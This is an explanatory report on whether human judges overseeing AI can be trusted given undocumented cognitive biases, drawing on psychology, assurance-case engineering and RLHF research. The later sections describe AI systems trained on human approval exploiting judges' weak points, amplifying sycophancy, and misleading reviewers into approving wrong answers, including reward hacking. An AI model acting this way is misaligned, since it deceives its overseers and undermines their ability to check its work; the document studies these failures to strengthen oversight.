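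The students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or overly optimistic deadlines. People usually notice these failings in themselves, for example when they miss a deadline. Pronin and colleagues argue that the blind spot mainly concerns biases that people don't notice in themselves. But in a survey of 76 airport travellers, the hardest biases to notice were mostly also the most embarrassing to admit, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of not noticing a bias from the effect of embarrassment.

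In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. These 79 then read that 70% to 80% of people do this, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 (24%) conceded that they had rated themselves too favourably, while 63% said that their ratings were accurate and 13% that they had been too modest. Some of the 79 probably were better than average, but if about half of the 91 students were, at least 33 of the 79 were wrong, compared with the 19 who conceded it.

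These studies were small, but larger ones have confirmed the main finding. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) repeated two of the experiments with 969 participants in total and plans published in advance. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. Unlike the students in the original study, they also claimed to have fewer everyday shortcomings than others, but the gap was larger for biases. Professionals show the same pattern. The paper cites research in which doctors thought that gifts from drug companies strongly affected their colleagues' judgement but not their own.

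The gap may not reflect a failure of self-knowledge. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) found it again in two experiments with 1,057 people and 18 biases, but they suggest in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* that the questions may partly create it. Participants read that people in general show a bias, then rate the average person. If they rate that person as biased, they are repeating what the researchers just told them, but they have been told nothing about themselves in particular. In the original study, students rated their own parents about as favourably as themselves, which fits this explanation.

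Mandel and colleagues also point out that self-ratings varied more than ratings of the average person, as their explanation predicts. This only weakly supports it, because self-ratings should vary more anyway. People differ in how biased they are, while everyone rating the average person is rating the same thing.

### Are clever people better at noticing their biases?

A company's most capable judges may not be the most aware of their own biases. *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) compared the size of people's blind spots for well-known cognitive biases, such as anchoring, with their self-reported scores on the SAT, a university admissions test, and with other measures of reasoning ability and thinking style. People who scored higher had slightly larger blind spots.

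West and colleagues also gave participants tasks that measured the biases directly. People with larger blind spots generally did no better on these tasks, so their performance did not justify their belief that they were less biased than others. Later research that used different biases and self-reported SAT scores did not find that the blind spot grew with ability.

Mandel and colleagues therefore measured ability with a reasoning test instead of asking for old exam results. In both experiments, ability correlated only weakly (0.20) with the size of the blind spot. Higher scorers were less susceptible to anchoring, to judging a decision by its outcome, and to accepting a bad argument because its conclusion was believable. They were no less susceptible to the other three biases in the experiment. For five of the six biases, people who thought they were less biased than others were no less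 biased in practice. Choosing able judges may therefore reduce some biases, but it will not make their opinions of their own bias reliable.

### What can a company learn by asking?

A company can take little reassurance from a judge who denies a bias, though a judge who reports one may give it a useful lead. In the debates about detective stories, for example, only 30% of participants correctly named the side whose arguments the researchers had manipulated.

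Suppose a bias affects 40% of a company's judges. When the company asks, a third of the affected judges say that it swayed them, and so do a fifth of the unaffected ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a judge who says no is affected is

(0.4 × 0.67) / (0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 36%,

barely less than the 40% chance before the company asked. These figures are invented, but any questionnaire that misses most affected judges will have a similar problem.

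Excluding judges who admit to a bias could do harm, because it would remove some of the most self-aware people and teach the others to deny their biases. Colleagues may notice a judge's bias more readily than the judge does, but they can also mistake ordinary disagreement for bias. An experiment that randomly varies the suspected influence doesn't rely on judges' admissions or colleagues' impressions, but researchers can only design one for an influence that somebody already suspects.

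### The list of known biases is still growing

Some common, easily demonstrated biases had no standard test until recently. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021) showed that people who try to improve something tend to add to it and overlook what they could take away. In one experiment, participants received a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single small brick at one corner. They could earn a dollar by making it stable enough to support a heavy brick, but each piece they added cost ten cents. The cheapest solution was to remove the small brick so that the roof sat flat on the structure below.

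Only 41% of participants removed the brick. In another group, the instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free, and 61% removed it. Nobody had told the first group that removing pieces cost anything, so many of them had apparently not thought of doing it. The researchers also found that only 11% of the suggestions staff and students had sent to a new university president involved getting rid of something. A reviewer who wants to improve a safety plan might likewise propose three more tests and never consider dropping a misleading one.

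Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) described a different bias in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For others, that share fell to 6% after the first few hundred dots. As blue dots became rare, this second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants about it or paid them to resist it.

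The same thing happened with more complicated judgements. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would have approved earlier. If people who monitor an AI system see fewer seriously harmful outputs each month, they may likewise begin to flag milder ones. The company's records could then show little improvement even though the system had become safer.

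Neither bias was a complete surprise, so the line between known and undocumented biases is not sharp. Psychologists had known since at least the 1960s that people judge things by comparison with others they have recently seen, and a reader of that research might have predicted what Levari and colleagues found. But a company that based a bias check on a standard list in 2017 would have had no reason to vary how often bad outputs appeared, or to count how often its reviewers suggested removing something.

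### A mistake about the hot hand

Lists of biases can also include errors that people do not make, or misdescribe ones that they do. Many basketball fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985) concluded that this was an illusion, and the belief became a standard example of people seeing patterns in random events. In one of their tests, 26 players from Cornell University took about 100 shots each. On average, they shot only slightly better after three hits in a row than after three misses, a difference small enough to be chance.

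The researchers had assumed that a player without a hot hand would, on average, score at the same rate after hits as after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) showed in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that this is false when someone calculates the rates separately for each player and then averages them. Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show why. For each of the eight equally likely sequences, take the flips that come directly after a head and work out what share of them are also heads:

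| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among those flips | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| TTT | 0 | – | – |

Two sequences have no flip that follows a head, so they drop out. The average share in the other six is

(100% + 50% + 0% + 0% + 100% + 0%) / 6 ≈ 42%.

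The coin is still fair. Across all the sequences, eight flips follow a head, and four of them are heads. The average is too low because it gives every sequence the same weight, regardless of how many flips follow a head. HHH has two such flips, both heads, but it counts the same as HTT, which has only one, a tail.

The effect is smaller in longer sequences, but larger when the researcher looks at longer streaks. For a player who takes 100 shots, makes half of them and has no hot hand, the success rate after three hits should on average be about eight percentage points lower than after three misses. The Cornell players did slightly better after hits, which was well above that benchmark. After the correction, Miller and Sanjurjo estimated that the players' success rate was more than ten percentage points higher after three hits than after three misses, so the data that had seemed to disprove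 the hot hand were evidence for it.

Fans may still exaggerate the hot hand. Those in the 1985 study estimated that a player who makes half of all shots would make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss. The corrected results do not show that a single shot makes a 19-point difference. But exaggerating a real effect is a different bias from seeing an effect that does not exist. A bias check based on the original study would have marked judges as biased just for believing in the hot hand.

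No one pointed out the error in print for about 30 years, even though the study was famous and was about how people misunderstand chance. Several later studies used the same kind of calculation, so they repeated the mistake and appeared to confirm the result.

### Unsuspected errors in physics

Physicists usually publish a measurement with a margin of uncertainty, which should cover both random variation and possible faults in the method. Later, better measurements show whether the margin was wide enough. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) examined the history of several constants, including the speed of light, and found that physicists had consistently made their margins too narrow.

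In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the available measurements of the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. He thought the question was more or less settled. The value accepted today is 299,792.458, so Birge's was too low by about four times its stated uncertainty. Several teams using different equipment had arrived at similarly low values, which made the result look secure. The teams may have agreed because researchers search harder for mistakes when their result disagrees with the accepted value, and stop searching once it agrees.

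In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) found the same problem on a much larger scale. He analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields, and compared the differences between measurements of the same quantity with their stated uncertainties. If errors followed a bell curve and researchers had estimated them correctly, two measurements would differ by more than five standard deviations about once in 1.7 million comparisons. In some of the data, such differences were up to 100,000 times as common, or about one comparison in 17.

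Not all of these errors came from cognitive biases. Faulty instruments, contaminated samples and mistakes in calculation can also produce a wrong result. In every case, the researchers did not know about the error when they stated their uncertainty. Physicists and medical researchers can measure the same quantity again with better instruments, but people who judge the safety of a future AI system have nothing comparable to measure yet.

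### Can anyone estimate how many biases remain?

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many species live in a forest, because some never turn up in their traps. They can estimate the missing number from how often they catch the rare ones. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. A common formula, due to the statistician Anne Chao, puts the number of unseen species at about

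*f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂),

where *f*₁ is the number of species that the ecologists have caught exactly once and *f*₂ the number they have caught exactly twice. With 20 species caught once and 10 caught twice, the estimate is 400 / 20 = 20 unseen species.

The same method is hard to apply to biases. It would mean counting how many independent research teams have reported each one, and psychologists have no rule for deciding whether two teams have reported the same bias, whereas ecologists can usually agree on whether two beetles belong to the same species. Roy-Stang and Davies write that researchers have identified more than 200 behavioural biases, but that some have several names and nobody has produced a scientific classification.

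Counting the same bias under two names can make the estimate of unseen biases much too high. Suppose that ten of the 20 biases reported once are really five biases, each reported by two teams under different names. Then only ten biases were reported once and 15 were reported twice, so the estimate falls from 20 unseen biases to 100 / 30, or about three.

Even with consistent names, researchers have to decide where one bias ends and another begins. Judges' figures moved towards both the $75,000 threshold in the electrician's case and the number in a music venue's name. A researcher could call both effects anchoring, or treat them as two biases because only the threshold had anything to do with the value of the claim. Biases also overlap. When people grow more confident in a wrong AI answer after researching it, one researcher may record confirmation bias and another automation bias, and both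 may be partly right.

Ecologists can treat the result of Chao's formula as a rough minimum because it tends to be too low when some species are harder to catch than others. Duplicate names for the same bias make biases look rarer than they are and can push the estimate above the true number, so the result can't be treated as a minimum for biases.

Psychologists also choose which biases to study based on what earlier papers have made popular, what they can test cheaply and what they can publish. Once a bias becomes famous, hundreds of teams look for it, so their reports are not independent discoveries. Other biases have almost no chance of turning up. For example, if people become too trusting of a safety scheme only after working on it for years, no number of half-hour online experiments will detect that bias.

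## Why does passing tests for known biases not limit the total error?

When a company's judges pass every bias check, the company learns only about the biases it tested. Nobody knows how many undocumented biases remain or how strong they are, so the company can't use the results to put an upper limit on the judges' total systematic error. The judges may also later answer questions very different from those in the tests.

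### The argument in steps

1. The total systematic error in the judges' verdicts combines the effects of the biases the company tested, the effects of everything it did not test, and interactions between them.
2. A successful bias check limits the effect of a tested bias on questions like those in the test.
3. The same check would succeed whether the untested part was small or large.
4. The checks therefore limit the total error only if the untested part is small.
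5. The company needs separate evidence that it is small, because the checks can't supply any.

The untested part includes undocumented biases, known biases that the team left out, and shared mistakes that are not habits of thought, such as an error that everyone in a field learned from the same textbook.

Step 3 follows from how invariance tests work. Suppose a monitoring method is unreliable, and 20% of unbiased judges would accept it anyway. An undocumented bias raises that to 30%. The company tests whether the order of the arguments matters, and finds that 31% of judges accept the method when the case for it comes first and 29% when it comes second. Without the undocumented bias, the figures would have been 21% and 19%, which also differ by two points. Random assignment spreads the undocumented bias evenly over both groups, so it cancels out when the company subtracts one figure from the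 other. The test therefore measures the effect of order fairly, but it can't detect anything that affects both groups equally.

Coherence tests have a similar gap, because a judge who is too optimistic about everything can still give answers that fit together.

### Five small biases and one large one

Suppose a panel of 101 judges decides by majority vote, and each judge would be right 65% of the time without any bias. The company tests five biases and shows that each moves verdicts by less than 2 percentage points. In the worst case, all five favour the wrong answer and together lower each judge's accuracy by almost 10 points. A sixth, untested bias lowers it by another 10.

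| Biases present | Each judge is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | over 99% |
| Five tested biases, all near their limit | about 55% | about 84% |
| The same five and the untested one | about 45% | about 16% |

The company can truthfully report "five biases tested, none above 2 points" in both the second and third cases. Stricter tests would not help much. To show that each of the five biases was below 1 point, the company would need about four times as many judges, or roughly 43,000 per version of each test. Even then, the panel could be no better than a coin toss if the sixth bias remained.

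Biases can also push in opposite directions and offset each other. If a known bias makes judges 4 points too strict and an unknown one makes them 10 points too lenient, they are 6 points too lenient overall. A company that trains its judges out of the known bias will then make their verdicts worse, because they will be 10 points too lenient.

Two features can also have little effect separately and a large effect together. In this invented example, the figures are the shares of judges who accept a weak argument:

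| | No author named | Famous author named |
|---|---|---|
| Short version | 50% | 51% |
| Long version | 51% | 62% |

A company that changes one feature at a time, starting from the short version with no author, finds two effects of 1 point each, but together they produce a shift of 12 points. The company can detect this by varying both features in one experiment. But five features have 26 possible combinations of two or more, and each needs enough judges. No experiment can deliberately combine a tested feature with one that nobody has thought of. For example, a company that has not thought about time pressure will miss an effect that is tiny in a quiet half-hour test but large when judges are rushing to approve a release.

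### Could the untested part be small anyway?

Resisting five tested biases does not show that a company's judges would probably resist a sixth. Even if the five were a random sample of all the biases that judges might have, the sample would be too small. If 45% of all biases had a large effect on these judges, the chance of picking five that did not would still be 0.55⁵, or about 5%. With about 20 biases tested, the chance of picking only ones without a large effect would be 5% if 14% of all biases had such an effect. With about 100 tested, the corresponding share would be 3%.

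However, the tested biases are not a random sample. Companies will mostly test for famous ones, which judges may have read about and learned to guard against. Passing a well-known anchoring test may therefore be weak evidence of how the judges handle an influence they have never heard of.

Researchers have hardly begun to study how people judge AI safety arguments, so even large biases in that task may have escaped attention. Psychologists may well have found the largest biases first in simple tasks they have studied for decades, because a large effect is easier to notice and takes fewer participants to demonstrate. But large effects can also go unnoticed for a long time, as happened with people's tendency to overlook what they could remove.

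### The judge as an oracle that is sometimes wrong

So far, the judges have faced the same kinds of question in the tests and in their real work. Researchers at UK AISI use a simple model to show what can happen when the questions change. They treat the human judge as an oracle, meaning a source of answers that an oversight method can query without access to the process that produces them. The oracle is a function, H, that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, because people do not always answer the same question in the same way.

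The researchers then assume that H does not make too many errors, but that nobody knows where the errors are:

*H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from the distribution μ.*

Here ε is a limit on the judges' errors, whereas in the safety case sketch it was a limit on the AI agent's errors. The assumption covers errors from every source, so it doesn't require a list of biases. But it means little until somebody specifies the distribution μ, which describes how often each question comes up.

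The total error could be measured over at least two distributions of questions. The natural distribution consists of the questions people ordinarily meet, while the induced distribution consists of those that trained AI systems put to them. In a debate, the judge usually rules only on the last point in dispute, and the debaters determine that point by choosing what to argue about. Debaters that have learned to win may steer towards points that rarely come up in ordinary work.

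Suppose judges are wrong on 1% of natural questions. Out of 100,000 such questions, they get 1,000 wrong. Now suppose a trained system asks them 1,000 questions, and 30% of these are of the kinds they get wrong. The judges then give at least 300 wrong answers, an error rate of 30%. The rate could be higher because the system may also ask questions that never occur in the natural distribution, which the 1% figure doesn't cover.

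The original error rate still gives some protection if the two distributions are not too different. If the system asks no question more than *K* times as often as people ordinarily meet it, then

error rate on the system's questions ≤ *K* × ε.

This holds because each question the judges get wrong can become at most *K* times as common. If ε is 1%, the limit is 30% when *K* is 30, and there is no limit when *K* is 100 or more.

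To keep the judges' errors at 1% when *K* is 30, a company would need an ε of about 0.03%. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, it would need the judges to answer about 9,000 natural questions with known answers and make no mistakes. The company would also have to know *K*. It can find the induced distribution by recording what its trained system asks, but it may not know the natural one. If the system asks something that people never ordinarily ask, no value of *K* is large enough.

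Even for a bias that the company tested, the limit may not hold if the questions change. Suppose a bias has no effect on 97% of ordinary questions and moves verdicts by 30 points on the other 3%. Its average effect is 0.9 points, well within a 2-point limit. If half of the trained system's questions are like that 3%, the average effect rises to 15 points. So step 2 of the argument applies only to questions like those in the test.

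### Can a researcher find the errors in the verdicts alone?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing people's behaviour is not enough to work out their biases. A company therefore can't find biases it hasn't already thought of just by recording its judges' verdicts, however many it records. The proof concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from what they do.

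Their model separates what a person does from what the person wants. The policy, π, describes what the person does in every situation. The reward function, *R*, describes how much the person values each action in each situation. The planner, *p*, turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skill and all their biases. So

*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees only the policy π and has to infer the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. A theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward function is.

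A judge who always picks the longer of two answers may want accurate answers and mistake length for accuracy. Or the judge may want long answers and be very good at choosing them. The judge may even want short answers and always do the opposite of what would get them. All three explanations predict the same choices, so watching the judge for longer will not show which is true. The problem remains even if the observer already knows the whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

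Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject the third explanation for being needlessly complicated, as scientists often do with explanations that seem absurd. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can describe it. Once the policy is known, a very short addition is enough to say that the person wants to do exactly what they do, so this empty explanation is among the simplest available. It is also easy to take a sensible explanation and reverse both what the person wants and how they pursue it, which leaves their behaviour unchanged. A person's values and their exact opposite therefore come out about equally simple.

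These results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language. The further claim that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the empty ones is a conjecture. The argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify a great deal, such as how strongly anchoring affects each person's judgement of each kind of thing. Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that researchers discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that people have no simple intuitive rule for telling a bias from a preference.

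Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The paper concludes that they must share some beliefs that observation alone can't provide, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable. It calls these beliefs normative assumptions. Every invariance test relies on one, that some feature should not matter. More data might reveal a new pattern in the verdicts, but somebody would still have to decide whether it was an error.

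### Questions of fact and questions of value

This problem is worse for questions of value than for questions of fact. Suppose a company asks judges to estimate whether a detection method will catch a more capable system. The company knows it wants the truth, so it does not have to infer a reward function. The judges may still agree and be wrong because they share a bias. But whether the method works does not depend on what they think, so other evidence may eventually settle the question, such as a new measurement or a later system that the method fails to catch.

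Suppose the question is how much privacy people should give up for a more helpful assistant. On many views of ethics, the right answer depends partly on what people want. If the judges consistently choose the more helpful assistant, they may care little about privacy, or they may care about it but overlook a risk that is hard to picture. Researchers cannot measure the right answer separately from people's preferences. They can describe the risk more vividly and see whether the judges change their minds, but the researchers then have to decide whether the vivid description corrected a bias or introduced one.

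An AI system that acts on a wrong guess about people's values could do badly even if it pursues the guessed values very competently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that, without further assumptions, every strategy falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some possible reward function.

Buhl and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by keeping questions of value out of their agent's tasks, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias on the remaining questions. The restriction makes sense, but it can't cover the whole decision to use the system. That decision depends on the factual question of how likely the system is to cause harm, but also on how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of value.

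### How safety engineers deal with incomplete lists

Engineers have a similar problem, because they can't list every way an aircraft or a medical device might fail. Good practice is to acknowledge this in the safety case and treat the completeness of the list as a claim that needs its own evidence.

Many safety cases argue that a system is safe because its designers have dealt with each hazard on a list. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) also requires the developer to show that the list contains every hazard and that the argument considers the hazards "both individually and in combination". Without this, dealing with each hazard on the list does not establish that the system is safe.

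*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has installed a new light. The bulb, the switch and the wiring all work, so the light seems to be fine. Somebody objects that a part that works now might fail soon. This challenges the claim that the three checks cover everything that matters, without contradicting anything the electrician found.

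Their method labels each claim as true, false or unsupported. While the objection stands, the claims that the list is complete and that the light is fine are both unsupported. The same labels apply to the claims of a company whose judges have passed five bias checks. What it says about those five biases may be true, but its claim that the total error is small is unsupported until the company gives some reason to think the checks leave out nothing important.

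Buhl and colleagues' sketch identifies three things that could prevent the idealised debate from finding the truth: the structure of the debate, the human judgements that go into it, and its sensitivity to small changes. They add a completeness claim, that there are no further problems, and suggest supporting it with red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to break the process. They make no such claim about the judges' biases, but record the possibility of unknown ones as a defeater and leave it open.

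Bloomfield and Rushby say engineers can support a claim that their list of hazards is complete with evidence that they carefully applied a well-established method of hazard analysis. But they admit that engineers "cannot know that all hazards have been identified". The engineers can therefore conclude only that nobody knows of any circumstances in which the system is unsafe, which is weaker than saying that it is safe in all circumstances. For human judges, the equivalent is that nobody knows of a bias that makes them unreliable. That conclusion is better supported if people have searched hard in a way that has worked before. Methods of hazard analysis have improved over decades partly because investigators studied accidents and found what earlier lists had missed. People who judge advanced AI systems have no comparable record to learn from.

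### Counting the doubts that are left

Some engineers use eliminative arguments, in which confidence in a claim grows as people find reasons to doubt it and rule them out. The idea goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute adapted it for safety cases. They illustrate three kinds of doubt with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Tweety may be a penguin, which would make the conclusion false. Tweety may be a bat, which would make the evidence false. Or Tweety may be a chick of a species that flies, which would leave the evidence true but the conclusion uncertain.

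As in the case of the chick, the test results can all be correct while untested biases leave the conclusion about the total error uncertain. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein discuss the same problem in *Eliminative Induction*, using the example of a keypad on a medical device. The designers have listed three faults that could make users enter a wrong number: pressing two keys at once, misreading ambiguous markings, and a key that registers twice. The argument relies on the rule that if the designers have dealt with every fault they identified, the keypad will not cause errors. This rule is open to doubt because they may not have identified every fault.

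The keypad example also includes the problem of changing questions. Suppose the logs from user trials show no mistakes caused by the markings. This is reassuring unless there were too few trials or the users or conditions were unusual. In the example, the designers know only that there were enough trials. If the trials took place in a quiet office but nurses use the device at night in an emergency, the logs do not show that the markings are clear enough for that use.

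The method expresses confidence as a count of the doubts ruled out. The claim that the keypad markings are clear scores "four out of six", because two of the six identified doubts remain. This score is not a probability, and it can mislead anyone who reads it as one, because a team can get a perfect score by failing to think of more biases. A company that thinks of five biases and rules them all out scores five out of five. If an employee then thinks of a sixth, the score falls to five out of six, although the judges have not changed and the company now understands them better.

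Goodenough and colleagues therefore tell readers to pay less attention to the total count and more to the doubts that remain. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a team could inflate its count by listing trivial variations of the same doubt. They would judge a search for doubts the way engineers judge a hazard analysis, by how well the method has worked in the past and how carefully the team applied it.

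An eliminative argument can't guarantee that the list of doubts is complete either. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes it as an argument that identifies all sources of doubt, but this can only be an aim. *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) acknowledges that nobody will ever identify all of them, since people may use a system in ways its designers never imagined. The paper writes its basic rule as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and "R, S, T, …" is an endless list of possible exceptions.

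Engineers often accept some remaining doubts if the risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby show that, under their assumptions, the probability that the main claim is false is at most the sum of three probabilities: that the argument has left something out, that some evidence is wrong, and that some step in the reasoning is wrong. If a company puts the chance that it has missed an important bias at 30% and the other two probabilities at 1% each, the main claim has at most a 32% chance of being false. Almost all of that 32% comes from the chance of a missed bias, so better evidence about the biases already on the list would barely change it.

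The company also needs a basis for the 30% figure. For a machine designed to survive two faults, engineers can use past records to estimate how often three occur. No such records exist for undocumented biases in people who judge AI safety, so any figure would be another human judgement that can't be checked against known answers.

### Isn't all evidence incomplete?

One could object that this argument would also count against taking medicines and crossing bridges, which people reasonably do even though no drug trial includes every kind of patient and no inspector knows every way a bridge could fail. Goodenough and colleagues accept that someone can always raise another doubt, but reply that at some point people decide they have resolved enough doubts and move on. A company that has tested its judges for every bias it could think of might claim that it is entitled to do the same.

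Incomplete evidence can still be good evidence, as the objection says, but a drug trial does not depend on a complete list of the ways a drug might do harm. Researchers give the drug to one group, withhold it from another and count how many people in each become ill or die. If the drug damages the liver in a way nobody predicted, the illnesses it causes can still appear in the count. In this respect, the trial is much more like testing judges against known answers than checking them for known biases.

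Even a measurement of the total error has to carry over from the test to real use, and ordinary induction relies on the two being alike. Suppose judges answer 10,000 questions with known answers, drawn at random from those they will face at work, and get 100 wrong. Their error rate at work should be close to 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8% to 1.2%. This estimate holds even if nobody knows what caused the mistakes, because an undocumented bias would affect the test and the work equally.

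The questions judges face in use can differ from the test questions when a system selects them. An owner who tries a thousand random keys in a lock learns little about how well it would resist a burglar searching for the one key in a million that opens it. A system trained to win human approval may similarly find the judges' weak points, even if nobody intended it to and the system has no plan to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues expect such training to concentrate the mistakes in AI-generated research among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

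This reply is weaker if people choose the questions and no system has learned from the judges' verdicts. The judges' work may then be much like the test, and if it is, ordinary induction is as reasonable as it is for bridges. Even when a system selects the questions, the danger depends on how far it can move from the natural distribution. A company can make the test more like the work by recording the questions its trained system asks and testing the judges on a random sample of them. In a non-verifiable domain, the company would still lack the answers. Further training could also change the questions again, so the result would apply only to the system as it was when the sample was taken.

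## What happens to an untested bias when AI is trained on the judgements?

Training can turn a small bias in the judges into a large one in the AI system. It makes the system more likely to repeat whatever earned approval, whether or not anyone has identified the bias. As the system learns, the judges see different questions from it and different answers to the same questions.

### Picking the best-rated answer

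One simple way to use ratings is best-of-*n* sampling, in which a system writes *n* answers to a question and the developer keeps the highest-rated one. Suppose the answers vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and one in five has a confident tone, regardless of its quality. The judges assess quality perfectly but add five points for a confident tone.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer sounds confident | Average quality of the chosen answer |
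|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50.0 |
| 10 | 28% | 90.7 |
| 100 | 71% | 97.9 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.5 |

The judges have a modest bias and prefer a random confident answer to a random hesitant one 55% of the time, instead of 50%. A company that tolerated shifts of up to eight points would approve these judges. But if it keeps only the highest-rated of every 1,000 answers, nearly every answer it keeps will sound confident. Quality also rises, so the company has no obvious reason to look for a problem.

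Tone decides among the best answers here because quality has a ceiling. Among 1,000 answers, dozens are nearly perfect, and the five-point bonus outweighs the differences between them. If quality followed a bell curve with no ceiling, and the judges still preferred confident answers 55% of the time, the share of confident answers would rise only to about 30%. A bias therefore has the most influence when judges see little difference in quality between the best answers, which may happen in a non-verifiable domain even when the difference is large.

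When judges give a bonus for a confident tone, this company loses about one point of quality at most. The same bonus would be more dangerous if judges gave it to research summaries that left out doubts about a safety test.

### When does training enlarge a bias?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for best-of-*n* sampling. Let *g* be 1 if an answer has some feature and 0 if it does not, and let *U* be the share of the system's answers that are rated no higher than this one. Choosing the best of *n* then changes the frequency of the feature by

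*n* × Cov(*g*, *U*ⁿ⁻¹),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the feature tend to have higher values of *U*ⁿ⁻¹. When *n* is 100, this value is 0.37 for an answer at the 99th percentile and 0.00003 for one at the 90th. Only the very highest-rated answers matter.

A bias check that measures an average effect can wrongly predict which way a bias will shift the AI's answers. Suppose jokes usually irritate the judges but occasionally delight them, so that on average a joke lowers an answer's rating. The check would find a bias against jokes. But if the funniest answers are rated above all the others, choosing the highest-rated of 100 answers will produce more jokes.

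Developers usually go further than choosing among answers and change the system itself. In a standard idealised model of this training, they maximise the rating but penalise departures from the original system, and a number β sets how hard they push for high ratings. The trained system gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times *e* to the power of β × rating. If a feature adds *b* points to the rating and is otherwise unrelated to it, then

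odds of the feature after training = odds before × *e*^(β*b*).

At the start, 20% of answers have a confident tone (odds of one to four), and the judges' bias gives those answers five extra points. With the same bias, training raises the share of confident answers to 29% when β is 0.1 and to 97% when β is 1.

Shapira and colleagues also examined sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with users even when they are wrong. They used questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On these questions, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set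 made a sycophantic answer more likely. On the rest, where corrections scored higher, it made one less likely.

The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the rating of any response that agrees with a user's mistake. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained system as little as possible. In the example of the confident tone, the right penalty would be five points. But developers can only penalise a feature they can detect, so they can't correct a bias they haven't identified.

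### Did people approve more wrong answers?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects human judges. They trained small AI models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. All the tasks had known answers, and the judges earned more for correct verdicts.

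| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, with judgements of the same task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, with general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, with two easy automatic tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval went to wrong answers. The judges had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

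Later work casts doubt on the training part of this experiment. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce reward hacking, meaning high scores without good work. After correcting the problems in one of the three experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

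The judges in the original study did approve more wrong answers, but ordinary training might not have produced answers like those. The programming experiment is also indirect evidence about human feedback, because the reward came from two automatic tests. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because their judges checked programs in much the same way, and the test results agreed with people's verdicts almost as closely as people agreed with each other.

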